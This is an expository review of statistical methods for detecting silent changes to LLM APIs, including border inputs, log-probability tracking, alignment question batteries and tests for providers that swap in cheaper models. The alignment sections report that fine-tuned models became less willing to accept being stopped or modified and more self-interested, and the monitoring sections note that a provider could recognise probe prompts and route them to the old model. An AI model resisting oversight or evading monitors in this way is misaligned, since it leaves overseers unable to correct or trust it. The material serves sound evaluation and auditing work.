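Chauvin and colleagues found many prompts that behave as if two logits were exactly equal, although in theory this should almost never happen. They attribute it to limited numerical precision and to small variations between runs of the same computation. To find these prompts, they send random one-token inputs three times each at temperature zero and keep the ones that produce more than one answer. A prompt with two equally likely answers passes this check 75% of the time.

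Chauvin and colleagues searched through 20,000 inputs on nine open-weight models and found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs per model. They also searched 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one border input on 102 of them. On most endpoints, this took fewer than 1,500 requests.

Border inputs mostly don't carry over from one model to another. If a prompt is a border input for one model, its odds of being one for a different model are only 1.07 times those of other prompts. For the same model at another provider, the ratio is 2.4. A tester therefore has to search separately on each endpoint, and search again after a change breaks the old ties.

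### Exact error rates for a tied prompt

The simplest test compares which tokens appear in the two samples. It reports drift if a token appears in the reference sample but not in the new one, or the other way round. Suppose k tokens tie, each with probability 1/k, and the tester has n₁ reference replies and n₂ new ones. Chauvin and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

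because a false alarm requires at least one sample to miss a token. They also prove that the miss rate is at most p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂, where p₁ is the share of the reference model's tied tokens that the changed model still gives, and p₂ is the share of the changed model's tokens that the reference model also gave.

With two tied tokens and a large reference sample, the false alarm rate is the probability that all the new replies are the same, 2^(1 − n₂). This is 25% for three new replies and 0.8% for eight. If the model changes and always gives one of the two tokens, the test misses the change only when every reference reply was that token too, which has probability 2^(−n₁). Ten reference replies bring this below 0.1%. Collecting more new replies reduces false alarms but doesn't make the test more likely to detect such a change.

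These figures depend on two tokens being equally likely. The next table gives the false alarm rate for other cases, assuming that the reference sample contains every token the model can produce for the prompt.

| New replies to one prompt | Two tokens, 50/50 | Three tokens, equal | Two tokens, 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 78% | 73% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 26% | 53% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 12% | 43% |
| 15 | 0.006% | 0.7% | 21% |

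The theorem assumes that tied tokens are equally likely, so it doesn't cover the last column. But a 90/10 prompt passes the three-reply search 27% of the time, and a tester who finds many such prompts would get far more false alarms than the theorem allows. Comparing how often each token appears, instead of only which tokens appear, reduces this problem.

When two tokens are evenly tied, no test can do much better than the simple one. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, with n replies from each model, the two error rates must add up to at least 2^(−(n + 1)). The general rule that their sum is at least one minus the total variation distance gives a stronger limit, 2^(−n). The simple test's sum is at most 5 × 2^(−n), so even a perfect test would need at most two fewer replies per model to reach the same total error.

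### Five prompts, three replies each

In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues used five border inputs, with 50 stored reference replies and three new replies to each. They calculated the total variation distance between the old and new token frequencies for each input and averaged the five distances. This continuous score lets the tester choose the threshold, which a yes-or-no comparison of tokens doesn't allow.

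Three replies per prompt are enough when the distances are averaged over the five prompts. If every tie is even and the stored frequencies are close to 50%, three identical replies give a distance of 0.5 and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. An unchanged model gives three identical replies to any one prompt 25% of the time, but to at least four of the five prompts only 1.6% of the time. If the test reports a change when at least four prompts get identical replies, it always detects a change that fully breaks four ties, meaning that the model now gives the same reply every time to each of those four prompts. It detects a change that fully breaks three ties 44% of the time, and one that breaks two ties 16% of the time.

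One prompt with eight replies would have a lower false alarm rate for about half the cost, but it would miss every change that left its tie intact. This can happen because the ties are only approximate and a very small change may not shift the logits enough. In the experiments, five prompts with ten replies each worked better than one prompt with 50 replies.

The reference sample is large because the tester pays for it only once. If two tokens are equally likely, three reference replies would miss one of them a quarter of the time. Fifty replies would almost never miss one, and they measure each token's frequency with a standard error of about seven percentage points. The initial stage cost less than half a cent per commercial endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues monitored.

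### Results on small changes

Chauvin and colleagues measured sensitivity with TinyChange, a benchmark that alters open-weight models by controlled amounts. It fine-tunes them for different numbers of steps, sets some of their weights to zero (pruning) or adds random noise to the weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* introduced it because earlier evaluations used a few large changes, which didn't show how small a change each method could detect.

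The results are areas under the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen comparison with a changed model scores higher than one with an unchanged model, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The border-input method reached 0.90 averaged over models and changes, and still reached 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring with this method would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Gao and colleagues' whole-completion test, adapted to temperature zero, reached 0.61 at that cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

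If both sets of scores were normal with the same spread, an area under the ROC curve of 0.90 would correspond to about 57% power at a 5% false alarm rate, and an area of 0.61 to about 11%. This conversion is rough because the average mixes obvious changes with nearly undetectable ones. Hourly monitoring also needs a false alarm rate far below 5%, which lowers the power of each check.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change as persistent if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for just as long. Eight endpoints met this standard. The provider Together AI had announced one of the changes, which redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Two others, on endpoints for a DeepSeek model, may reflect a similar replacement. The cause of the rest is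 unknown.

The 0.5 threshold is strict. When a tied prompt starts returning only one of its two old tokens, the distance is only about 0.5, and a larger distance usually means a new token has appeared. Some smaller changes may therefore not have been counted.

### Log-probability tracking

If an API returns log-probabilities, the tester can read the model's probabilities from one reply, with slight noise, instead of estimating them by counting tokens. Suppose a token's log-probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a change to the model shifts its average by 0.01. A two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power then needs about 16 replies from each version of the model. Detecting the same shift from tokens sampled at temperature 1 would take hundreds of thousands of replies.

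*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a simple test in which the tester repeatedly sends the single letter "x" and requests one token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidate tokens. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the tester assigns it the lowest log-probability on that list. The test statistic is the absolute difference between the two models' average log-probabilities for each token, averaged over all tokens. As with whole completions, a permutation test sets the threshold.

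The choice of prompt matters little with this method. The area under the ROC curve varied by only about 0.01 across prompts from about 1.5 to 33 tokens long. A tester who sees log-probabilities can measure a small shift in the logits on almost any prompt, without the tie needed to make the shift visible from tokens alone.

The first version of TinyChange contained 290 variants of five models. With ten replies from each model, log-probability tracking reached an area of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. A third method, which compared accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, reached 0.878. Its 95% confidence interval (0.802 to 0.944) overlaps widely with that of log-probability tracking (0.864 to 0.958), so the difference between their areas is uncertain. The algebra questions cost $332 a year, compared with $0.14 for log-probability tracking.

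The $0.14 a year for log-probability tracking isn't directly comparable with the $2.20 for border inputs. The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so ten new replies take ten hours to collect, while the $2.20 pays for 15 replies every hour. Collecting ten replies every hour would raise the cost of log-probability tracking to about $1.40 a year. Chauvin and colleagues also used more models and smaller changes than the first version of TinyChange. When they ran both methods on the same benchmark, log-probability tracking was still somewhat more accurate.

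Some changes were hard to detect in both studies. Log-probability tracking was much worse at detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. After one training step on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, LoRA had changed the weights about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning had.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* also monitored 189 commercial endpoints hourly for more than four months in 2025 and flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. This monitoring used a strict threshold of 12 standard deviations above the recent average, and a minimum size, instead of the permutation test. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect them to stay the same. None of the four providers the researchers contacted confirmed a specific change. Two didn't reply, and two declined to give details.

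### What a broken tie means

A broken tie shows that something in the model or its serving system has changed, but not whether the model now refuses more requests, gives worse advice or behaves as before in every way that matters. In one of the 37 flagged changes, for example, the text of the top tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* attributes this to a probably superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. More replies would have made the detection more certain without showing whether the change mattered. The paper therefore suggests using cheap probes to decide when to run more expensive tests of behaviour.

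The same sensitivity makes border inputs react to harmless changes in serving, such as server load. Zhu and Zhang (2026) found in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* that load could raise disagreement between repeated requests more than eightfold. Border inputs also show only that the model differs from the baseline. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) points out that they don't establish which model the baseline was, so they can't expose a provider that served the wrong model from the start.

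An unbroken tie is fairly good evidence that the weights are the same, but it covers only the first token. A provider could make answers shorter by making the end-of-text token more likely, which might not change the first token. It could also recognise the monitoring prompts and send them to the old model.

### Endpoints without a usable probe

A model can have border inputs at one provider and none at another. In an earlier search of 93 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found dozens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 through Anthropic's own API but none in almost 15,000 requests through Amazon's. DeepSeek V3.2 had dozens at the provider Parasail and none on DeepSeek's own API. This is consistent with many of the ties coming from how providers run the model, so finding none is only weak evidence about the model itself. Raising the temperature let Chauvin and colleagues find more border inputs, but these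 were less selective.

Single-token probes are harder to use on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. If the API hides those steps, the tester can't see the first token. This ruled out two endpoints on Amazon's service. Other endpoints returned visible text only after the tester paid for up to several hundred reasoning tokens per request.

Some newer APIs don't let the tester set the temperature. OpenRouter (2026), a gateway to many providers' models, lists temperature as unsupported and ignored for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-5 API accepts only the default temperature of 1, according to an error message that a developer posted in the forum thread *GPT-5 models*.

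Log-probabilities aren't a dependable substitute, since only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter in 2025 returned them. According to an error message in another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, OpenAI doesn't support them for reasoning models, although users still got some from GPT-5.1.

Single-token probes can still detect large changes at temperature 1. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for random numbers, colours, animals and similar one-word answers in four languages. Models' answers to such questions are far from random and follow characteristic patterns. Bruckner compared each model's answers with those of other models and with a second sample from the same model. With eight question-and-language combinations, or about 120 queries, the equal error rate was 10.6%, meaning that the test rejected the right model 10.6% of the time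 and accepted a wrong one equally often. Using all 40 combinations, with five times as many queries, lowered the rate only to 7.3%, perhaps because some models answer almost alike.

These queries are cheap, but they test for a much larger change than the border inputs do. Bruckner's error rates are for telling one model from another, so they don't show that 120 queries could detect a single step of fine-tuning. The tester must also switch reasoning off, so the method can't be used on models that always reason.

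## A battery of alignment questions

To find out whether a changed model behaves worse, not just differently, an evaluator has to ask about the behaviours that matter. In an October 2026 preprint, Kaplan used 30 questions for each of two behaviours. The smallest detectable drift was about three percentage points for a model that gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for models that gave it less often. The questions also missed almost all the effect of harmful training on one model, because that model reasoned before answering.

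### The questions and the doses

Kaplan calls each question a stem and asks it in six wordings. One set of stems tests self-interest by checking whether the model declines resources or access that its task doesn't need. Another tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Kaplan also adds 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, in one wording each. A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, labels the replies, and the score is the percentage it labels as aligned.

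To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 medical questions with answers. The share of subtly harmful answers ranged from 0% to 100% across versions, while the questions and amount of training stayed the same. The reference model in the main comparisons is the version trained only on correct answers.

The choice of reference matters because correct advice also changed the models. It lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 points on Llama and by 31 points on Qwen with reasoning switched off. Outside auditors usually have only the original model to compare with, so they would count this change as drift too.

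### The null test

Every version of each model answered every prompt twice. The expected difference between two samples from the same version is zero, even if the classifier is biased, because the bias affects both equally. Any difference between them therefore shows how much apparent drift chance can produce. On self-interest, this difference was typically about three points.

Kaplan ran this null test on 40 combinations of model and settings. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 self-interest tests, one of the 40 oversight tests and none of the 40 harmful-request tests. Three false alarms in 120 tests are consistent with a true false alarm rate between 0.5% and 7%, a range that includes the intended 5% but is too wide to confirm it. This check is useful because Kaplan calculates the intervals with the bootstrap, which resamples the stems and can be unreliable in small samples.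 Jarmak cites a reinforcement-learning experiment with few runs in which a bootstrap gave false alarms about 10% of the time.

The null test measures only the noise within one session. When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen on different servers, its self-interest score varied by up to about three points, and one of these differences was statistically significant. A larger sample doesn't remove this kind of difference, so both models need to run on the same server.

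### What 30 stems can detect

On the self-interest questions, Qwen with reasoning on gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, and its minimum detectable drift (2.8 standard errors) was 3.2 points. With reasoning off, Qwen gave the aligned answer about 85% of the time, and the minimum was 6.5 to 8 points. Llama gave it about 63% of the time, and its minimum was 8.3 to 10.8 points. As with refusal rates, drift is easier to detect when nearly all the answers are the same.

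The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of stems, so detecting a five-point drift in Llama, or in Qwen with reasoning off, would take 50 to 140 stems. With the 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable drift is 11 to 23 points. By the same rule, detecting a five-point drift would take roughly 170 to 760 requests.

Each model answers 30 question stems on self-interest, each in six wordings and twice per wording, for a total of 360 answers. The table compares Kaplan's minimum detectable drifts with those for 360 independent answers from each model, calculated from the aligned rates. The last column gives the number of independent answers per model needed to match Kaplan's precision.

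| Comparison | Kaplan's minimum (points) | With 360 independent answers | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% harmful against 0% | 3.2 | 4.1 | 590 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 0% harmful against unmodified | 6.5 | 7.4 | 460 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% harmful against 0% | 8.0 | 7.3 | 300 |
| Llama, 0% harmful against unmodified | 10.8 | 10.1 | 310 |

The answers are far from independent, but the precision is about the same as if they were, and sometimes better, because two effects of reusing the same stems roughly cancel out.

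### Clustering and pairing

A model's twelve answers to each stem are clustered, so they provide less information than twelve independent answers would. Pairing the two versions' scores by stem makes a change easier to detect, because a difficult stem lowers both scores and its difficulty cancels out in the difference.

The usual correction for clustering can be badly wrong for a comparison of two models. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, five from each of four models. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.90 and reduces the 2,400 answers to an effective sample of 407. The paper applies this correction when it compares groups of prompts, but not when it compares models. Every model answered every prompt, and reusing the prompts makes that comparison more precise.

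Pairing doesn't remove all the clustering, because a change can affect some questions more than others. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) repeated each coding task 13 times and found design effects of 2.4 to 12.4 for the paired differences. With a design effect of 12.4, 13 repeats of a task provide little more information than one.

Kaplan's design effects for paired differences range from 0.9 to 3.0, with the highest values at large drifts. At 75% harmful advice with reasoning off, some stems changed much more than others. The 95% interval for the drift is 18.5 points wide, whereas 360 independent answers from each model would give about 12 points. The drift is 30 points, so the wider interval hardly affects detection, but it makes the size of the drift less certain.

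The value of 0.9 comes from Qwen with reasoning on, where nearly every answer is aligned. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) warns that the estimated correlation can fall to zero this close to the ceiling, because there is little variation left to measure. Such an estimate would not be enough evidence to treat the answers as independent, so it is safer to plan for a design effect of at least 1.

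As with McNemar's test, these calculations need the results for each question. Kaur notes that Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 leaves them out. It reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but not how many of the sampled responses to each prompt were harmful, so a reader can't work out the rate per response, which is what users experience. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that does the paired and clustered calculations from question-level results.

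### More questions or more answers

Miller extends the variance formula for one model's average score to paired comparisons, which helps an evaluator choose between writing new questions and repeating the old ones. At the 5% level with 80% power, the number of questions is

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ₁²/K₁ + σ₂²/K₂) / δ²

where δ is the drift and ω² is the variance between questions in the true difference between the models. For the reference model, σ₁² is the average variance of repeated answers to one question, and K₁ is the number of answers to each. σ₂² and K₂ are the same quantities for the changed model. As before, repeated answers shrink only the σ² terms.

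In Miller's example, σ₁² and σ₂² are both 1/6, ω² is 1/9, and there are 198 questions. Increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable drift from 13.2 to 7.5 points. A hundred answers per question would lower it only to 6.7 points, and no number would lower it below 6.6. Further repeats help little once (σ₁² + σ₂²)/K is well below ω². In this example, the two are equal at K = 3.

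New questions use answers more efficiently. About 610 questions with one answer each would also give a minimum of 7.5 points, with 610 answers from each model instead of 1,980. But questions cost money to write and review. If a new question costs c times as much as one answer from each model, the cheapest design has about

K = √(c × (σ₁² + σ₂²)/ω²)

answers per question. With Miller's variances, that is about two answers if c is 1, and 17 if c is 100.

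Later measurements suggest that repeats often help more than in Miller's example. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that variation between answers to the same question usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On the coding test HumanEval, the difference between two models typically has to reach 11 points to be significant without pairing or repeats, 8 points with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over many answers. Wang used only tests of correctness and didn't account for clustered questions, so the result may not carry over to alignment questions with several wordings.

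Temperature also affects whether more of the noise comes from repeated answers or from the choice of questions. On CRUXEval, another coding test, variation between repeated answers caused most of the noise at a temperature of 0.8, but the choice of questions caused most of it at 0.2. Lowering the temperature to reduce noise is therefore risky. In one of Miller's examples, setting it to zero removes the variation between repeated answers but triples the variance between questions, which repeats can't reduce. Lowering the temperature also means testing the model at a setting that its users may not have.

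Kaplan attributes 73% to 96% of the variability in a paired comparison of single replies to the models' randomness. More answers to the same stems reduce this randomness, but whether they help as much as new stems depends on the drift. At 100% harmful advice with reasoning off, the design effect is 3.0, which with twelve answers per stem implies a correlation of 0.18 between the paired differences within a stem. Averaging twelve answers removes most of the random noise but none of the variation between stems, which then makes up about 73% of the remaining variance. Even unlimited answers would therefore narrow the interval by only about 15%. When the design effect is close to 1, as at 75% harmful advice with reasoning on, extra answers to the same stems should help almost as much as new stems.

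### Noise from the judge

A better classifier would barely improve Kaplan's precision. When the classifier scored 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and its inconsistency accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in each comparison. Removing even 16% would lower the minimum detectable drift by only about 8%, the same as adding six stems to the original 30. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) had similarly found that the inconsistency of a judge rating responses from 1 to 7 made up 8% of the variance of a paired score for one model and 12% for another.

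In other work, judges matter much more. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges rate the safety of 141 responses. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and disagreements between judges about particular responses added another 16.7%. In Messing's safety and ideology examples, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% too small. Rating more responses with the same judge doesn't reduce this error.

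Messing measures how much an average safety rating depends on the choice of judge, while Kaplan measures how consistently one judge scores the difference between two models. A judge that is equally strict with both models doesn't affect that difference, which is an advantage of testing for drift instead of certifying that a failure rate is below a limit. For certification, the evaluator must correct for the judge's errors, and Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Noisy but Valid* that having to estimate the error rates significantly reduces statistical power.

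But a judge isn't always equally strict with both models. In Kaplan's earlier study, two judges' ratings of the same version of a model differed by up to 0.2 points, when the smallest difference of interest was 0.3. In the drift study, with reasoning off, the classifier rated Qwen five points more aligned after training on correct advice, while a judge using the seven-point scale rated it slightly lower than before. The direction of such a small drift can depend on the judge, and using more stems wouldn't settle the disagreement.

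### Many behaviours at once

An evaluator who doesn't know which behaviour has changed may want to test several. If the tests are independent and each uses the 5% level, an unchanged model has a 30% chance of failing at least one of seven tests and will almost certainly fail at least one of 100. The Bonferroni correction raises the significance threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 2.69 for seven tests and 3.48 for 100. The required sample for each behaviour is proportional to (z + 0.84)², where z is the threshold.

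| Behaviours tested | Threshold (standard errors) | Sample per behaviour | Total sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 2.69 | 1.6 | 11 |
| 100 | 3.48 | 2.4 | 240 |

The correction itself adds fairly few stems, since very large deviations are rare under the normal distribution. Most of the total comes from writing separate questions for each behaviour. Detecting a five-point change on any one of seven behaviours takes about 80 to 220 stems per behaviour instead of 50 to 140, or roughly 560 to 1,560 altogether. Holm's method, which *Code-Anchored Review Feedback* uses, never detects fewer changes than Bonferroni and can detect more when several behaviours have changed.

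A single overall score avoids the correction but can hide drift in individual behaviours. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested the original Qwen and its fine-tuned versions with 47 stems covering seven behaviours. Across all seven, training on 100% harmful advice changed the aligned rate by only −2.6 points (interval −8.2 to +2.4). But self-interest worsened by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, though the oversight result was borderline.

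Suppose an evaluator testing a single behaviour needs N answers to detect a drift in it. If only one of seven behaviours has drifted, the overall score changes by a seventh as much, and a pooled test of that score needs 49N answers in total. Seven separate tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, need about 11N in total. If two behaviours have drifted equally, the pooled test needs about 12N. If all seven have drifted equally, it needs only N and is much better than separate tests. Kaplan's preliminary results show large changes in at most two behaviours, which favours separate tests.

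An evaluator can also use a small first run to choose the behaviours and then test them on new questions, as Kaplan did. The second test has to correct only for the behaviours it includes. New questions also give a fairer estimate, because the first run probably overstated the drift of a behaviour chosen for its large drift. The self-interest drift fell from about 18 points in the first run to 12 on the new questions.

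### Reporting that no drift was found

When a test finds no significant drift, the evaluator still needs to say how much drift there could be. The minimum detectable drift is useful for planning but doesn't use the observed result, so Kaplan also reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. The interval is 90% because the claim combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a fall in the score larger than the bound and one to rule out a rise larger than the bound.

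| Self-interest comparison | Measured drift | 90% interval | Equivalence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% harmful against 0% | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.9 | ±2.9 |
| Llama, 0% harmful against unmodified | −2.2 | −8.6 to +4.2 | ±8.6 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% harmful against 0% | −4.7 | −9.2 to +0.3 | ±9.2 |

None of these drifts is significant at the 5% level, but only the first result rules out a drift of five points. The last drift is probably real, since larger doses of harmful advice produced steadily larger drifts.

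Showing that a model has not drifted by five points takes slightly more data than detecting a five-point drift. If the true drift is zero, 80% power requires the five-point limit to be 2.93 standard errors from zero, compared with 2.80 for detection, so the test needs about 9% more stems. If the model has drifted by two points, the number of stems roughly doubles, because the confidence interval has less room before it crosses the limit.

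The evaluator should choose the acceptable range before seeing the data, since otherwise they could easily pick one that the result satisfies. Kaplan did this in the earlier study, setting the limit at 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. With 220 prompts, the 95% interval was about ±0.11, and narrowing it to ±0.05 would take about 1,100 prompts. In the drift study, Kaplan used ±5 percentage points as a reference but hadn't set it as an equivalence limit before taking the measurements.

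A drift can also be statistically significant and still fall within the acceptable range. One comparison in the earlier study involved a way of speeding up Llama that in theory leaves its output distribution unchanged. The measured difference was −0.14, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to −0.01, which excludes zero but lies entirely within ±0.3. With enough prompts, almost any real difference becomes significant, so the acceptable range has to be set by judging which differences matter.

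### Drift that appears only without reasoning

Kaplan measured self-interest drift in the version of Qwen trained on 75% harmful advice. The drift was 1.2 points with reasoning on and 30.4 points with reasoning off, using the same weights and questions. The table gives drift as the change in the aligned rate, in percentage points, compared with the version trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
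|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama, which has no reasoning phase | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

The medical questions showed the same pattern. At 75% harmful training data, Qwen gave harmful advice on 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off.

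More stems would not have revealed the larger drift, because an evaluator cannot measure the drift in one set-up with samples from another. If the true drift with reasoning on is 1.2 points, it would take about 210 stems to detect it with 80% power, and the evaluator would then have a precise estimate of that small change. The equivalence bound of ±2.9 points is correct, but only for the model with reasoning on.

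A little reasoning hid most of the drift at this dose. In a separate experiment, Kaplan limited the number of tokens Qwen could use before answering. The drift was 21 points with no tokens and 5 points with 256, even though the limit usually cut the reasoning short. The reasoning was aligned about as often as the answers, so the answers didn't seem to conceal bad intentions.

Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, may mainly have changed how Qwen answers directly. Reasoning may also give Qwen's original safety training more influence. Reasoning made every version more aligned, which left less room for differences and could explain part of the effect, but this can't account for a gap of nearly 30 points. The experiments don't show which explanation is right. They involved two small models, and larger ones may behave differently. Most doses also had only one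 training run.

Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off. This is easy with open-weight models, but some commercial models always reason, so their users can't run the test that exposed the drift in Qwen.

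## A provider that swaps the model on some requests

The calculations so far assume that a change affects every response. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that affected only some. From 5 August 2025, Anthropic's systems sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, initially 0.8%, to servers configured for a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

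A fault like this is hard to see in an average score. Suppose accuracy on some test is normally 80% but drops to 60% on misrouted requests. If misrouting affects 16% of requests, overall accuracy falls by 3.2 points, which takes about 1,000 questions to detect. If it affects 0.8%, accuracy falls by 0.16 points, which takes about 387,000. Anthropic blames the slow discovery partly on noisy evaluations and partly on Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes.

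A provider could also do this on purpose, by answering some requests with a cheaper model and billing for the advertised one. This is hard for an outside tester to detect because the swap affects few responses and honest providers also differ from one another. With 200 requests, a recent test detects a 10% swap between a third of the time and almost always, depending mainly on the substitute model. It misses one other substitute completely, even with 400 requests.

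### Diluted drift

Let R be the output distribution of the substitute and ρ (rho) the share of requests it answers. The tester then samples from

Q = (1 − ρ)P + ρR

If a score's average is Δ higher under R than under P, it is only ρΔ higher under Q. The required sample size is proportional to the inverse square of this difference, and so to 1/ρ². Detecting a 10% swap from an average therefore takes about 100 times as many responses as detecting a full replacement. If the two models' averages are one standard deviation apart, a tester who knows P needs 619 responses to detect a 10% swap with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate.

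For most kinds of output, the Neyman-Pearson test can't avoid this. When ρ is small, the relative entropy is approximately ½ρ²χ², where χ² = Σ (R(x) − P(x))²/P(x), and the small-drift formula becomes

n = (z_α + z_β)² / (ρ²χ²)

But χ² becomes very large if R often gives responses that P almost never gives, and the approximation then fails. In that case the tester can simply wait for such a response. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, call it a tell. If a share q of the substitute's responses are tells and the reference model never gives one, the probability of seeing none in n responses is (1 − ρq)ⁿ. For a miss rate of β, the tester needs about

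n = ln(1/β) / (ρq)

responses, which is proportional to 1/ρ. If half the substitute's responses are tells, a 10% swap takes 32 responses to detect with 80% power. The table compares the two approaches, with the earlier refusal example as a second test of averages.

| Share of requests swapped | Refusal rate, 5% against 10% | Average score, one standard deviation apart | Tells in half the substitute's responses |
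|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 149 | 7 | 3 |
| 16% | 4,820 | 242 | 20 |
| 10% | 12,100 | 619 | 32 |
| 0.8% | 1.84 million | 96,600 | 402 |

### Finding tells

The last column assumes that the reference model never gives a tell. With 32 responses, false alarms stay below 5% only if the reference model gives a tell at most 0.16% of the time. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low takes about 1,900 reference responses with no tells. If the reference model gives tells 1% of the time, the tester has to see three before raising an alarm, which raises the sample from 32 responses to 72.

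Some faults produce obvious signs. Another of Anthropic's bugs that August occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters, which should detect such a fault much sooner than a benchmark average would.

If the substitute writes normal text, the tester has to choose prompts that the two models answer differently. Zhang and colleagues ask models for random digits, because each model has its own biases in choosing them. They mixed real responses from 17 commercial models and measured how many responses it took to distinguish mixed from unmixed batches reliably (an area under the ROC curve of 0.95). The median was about 64 responses for a 5% swap, 32 for 10%, 16 for 20% and 8 for 40%, which fits the 1/ρ rule.

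The version proposed for actual audits is less efficient but controls false alarms better. It uses a fixed batch of 80 responses, and the number of responses needed to detect a swap scales as 1/ρ². With a 30% swap, its power averaged 85% across 218 of the 272 pairs of models, and its false alarm rate was 1.7%. The average excludes the other 54 pairs, in which the models were too alike, often because they came from the same family, or the advertised model's answers weren't distinctive. A provider looking for a cheap substitute may well choose one from the same family.

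Factual questions can work in a similar way. *What the Middleman Delivers* tests 20 relays, which are services that resell access to other companies' models. It uses questions that the official model answers correctly and cheaper models tend to miss. Nine relays gave significantly different answers from the official API for at least one model. In a repeat test 11 to 18 days later, the result changed between significant and not significant for 7 of 35 combinations of relay and model. The relays may have changed how they routed requests, or the results may have been close to the threshold both times.

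All these sample sizes also apply only if the provider chooses a model separately for each request. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so a follow-up to a misrouted request usually went to the same wrong server. Suppose a tester sends 200 requests as ten conversations of 20, and the provider sends each whole conversation to one model. If it swaps the model for 10% of conversations, there is a 35% chance that all ten reach the right model, and then no test of the responses can detect the swap. Sending 200 separate requests avoids this problem, unless the provider assigns each account to one model.

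### Many acceptable versions of the same model

A provider that never swaps the model can still return different text from the tester's reference. It may use another temperature, add a default system prompt, apply a repetition penalty (which lowers the probability of words that have already appeared), or run the model with different software. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same weights on the same hardware at temperature zero with six different programs. One small reasoning model's score on a school mathematics test varied by 16.6 points, or by 4.9 points without the lowest-scoring program, Ollama. Ollama's answers differed from the reference program's on 27% of the questions. A larger model's scores on the same test were within 0.1 points of each other across all six programs.

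Even with one program and fixed settings, the output distribution can vary. Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab that batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. A model's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) finds that the type and number of processors also affect the output. In *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), these effects were negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1, but significant for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. Border inputs are therefore especially sensitive to these effects, because they rely on near-ties between tokens.

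A test that compares a provider with a single P treats all these differences as drift. Suppose an honest provider's system prompt raises the refusal rate from 5% to 5.5%. Sending 10% of requests to a substitute that refuses 10% of the time would produce the same rate. A test with 12,100 responses, enough to detect the swap with 80% power, would therefore also flag the honest provider 80% of the time. With ten times as many responses, it would flag both almost every time. A large enough sample flags every honest provider that differs measurably from the reference.

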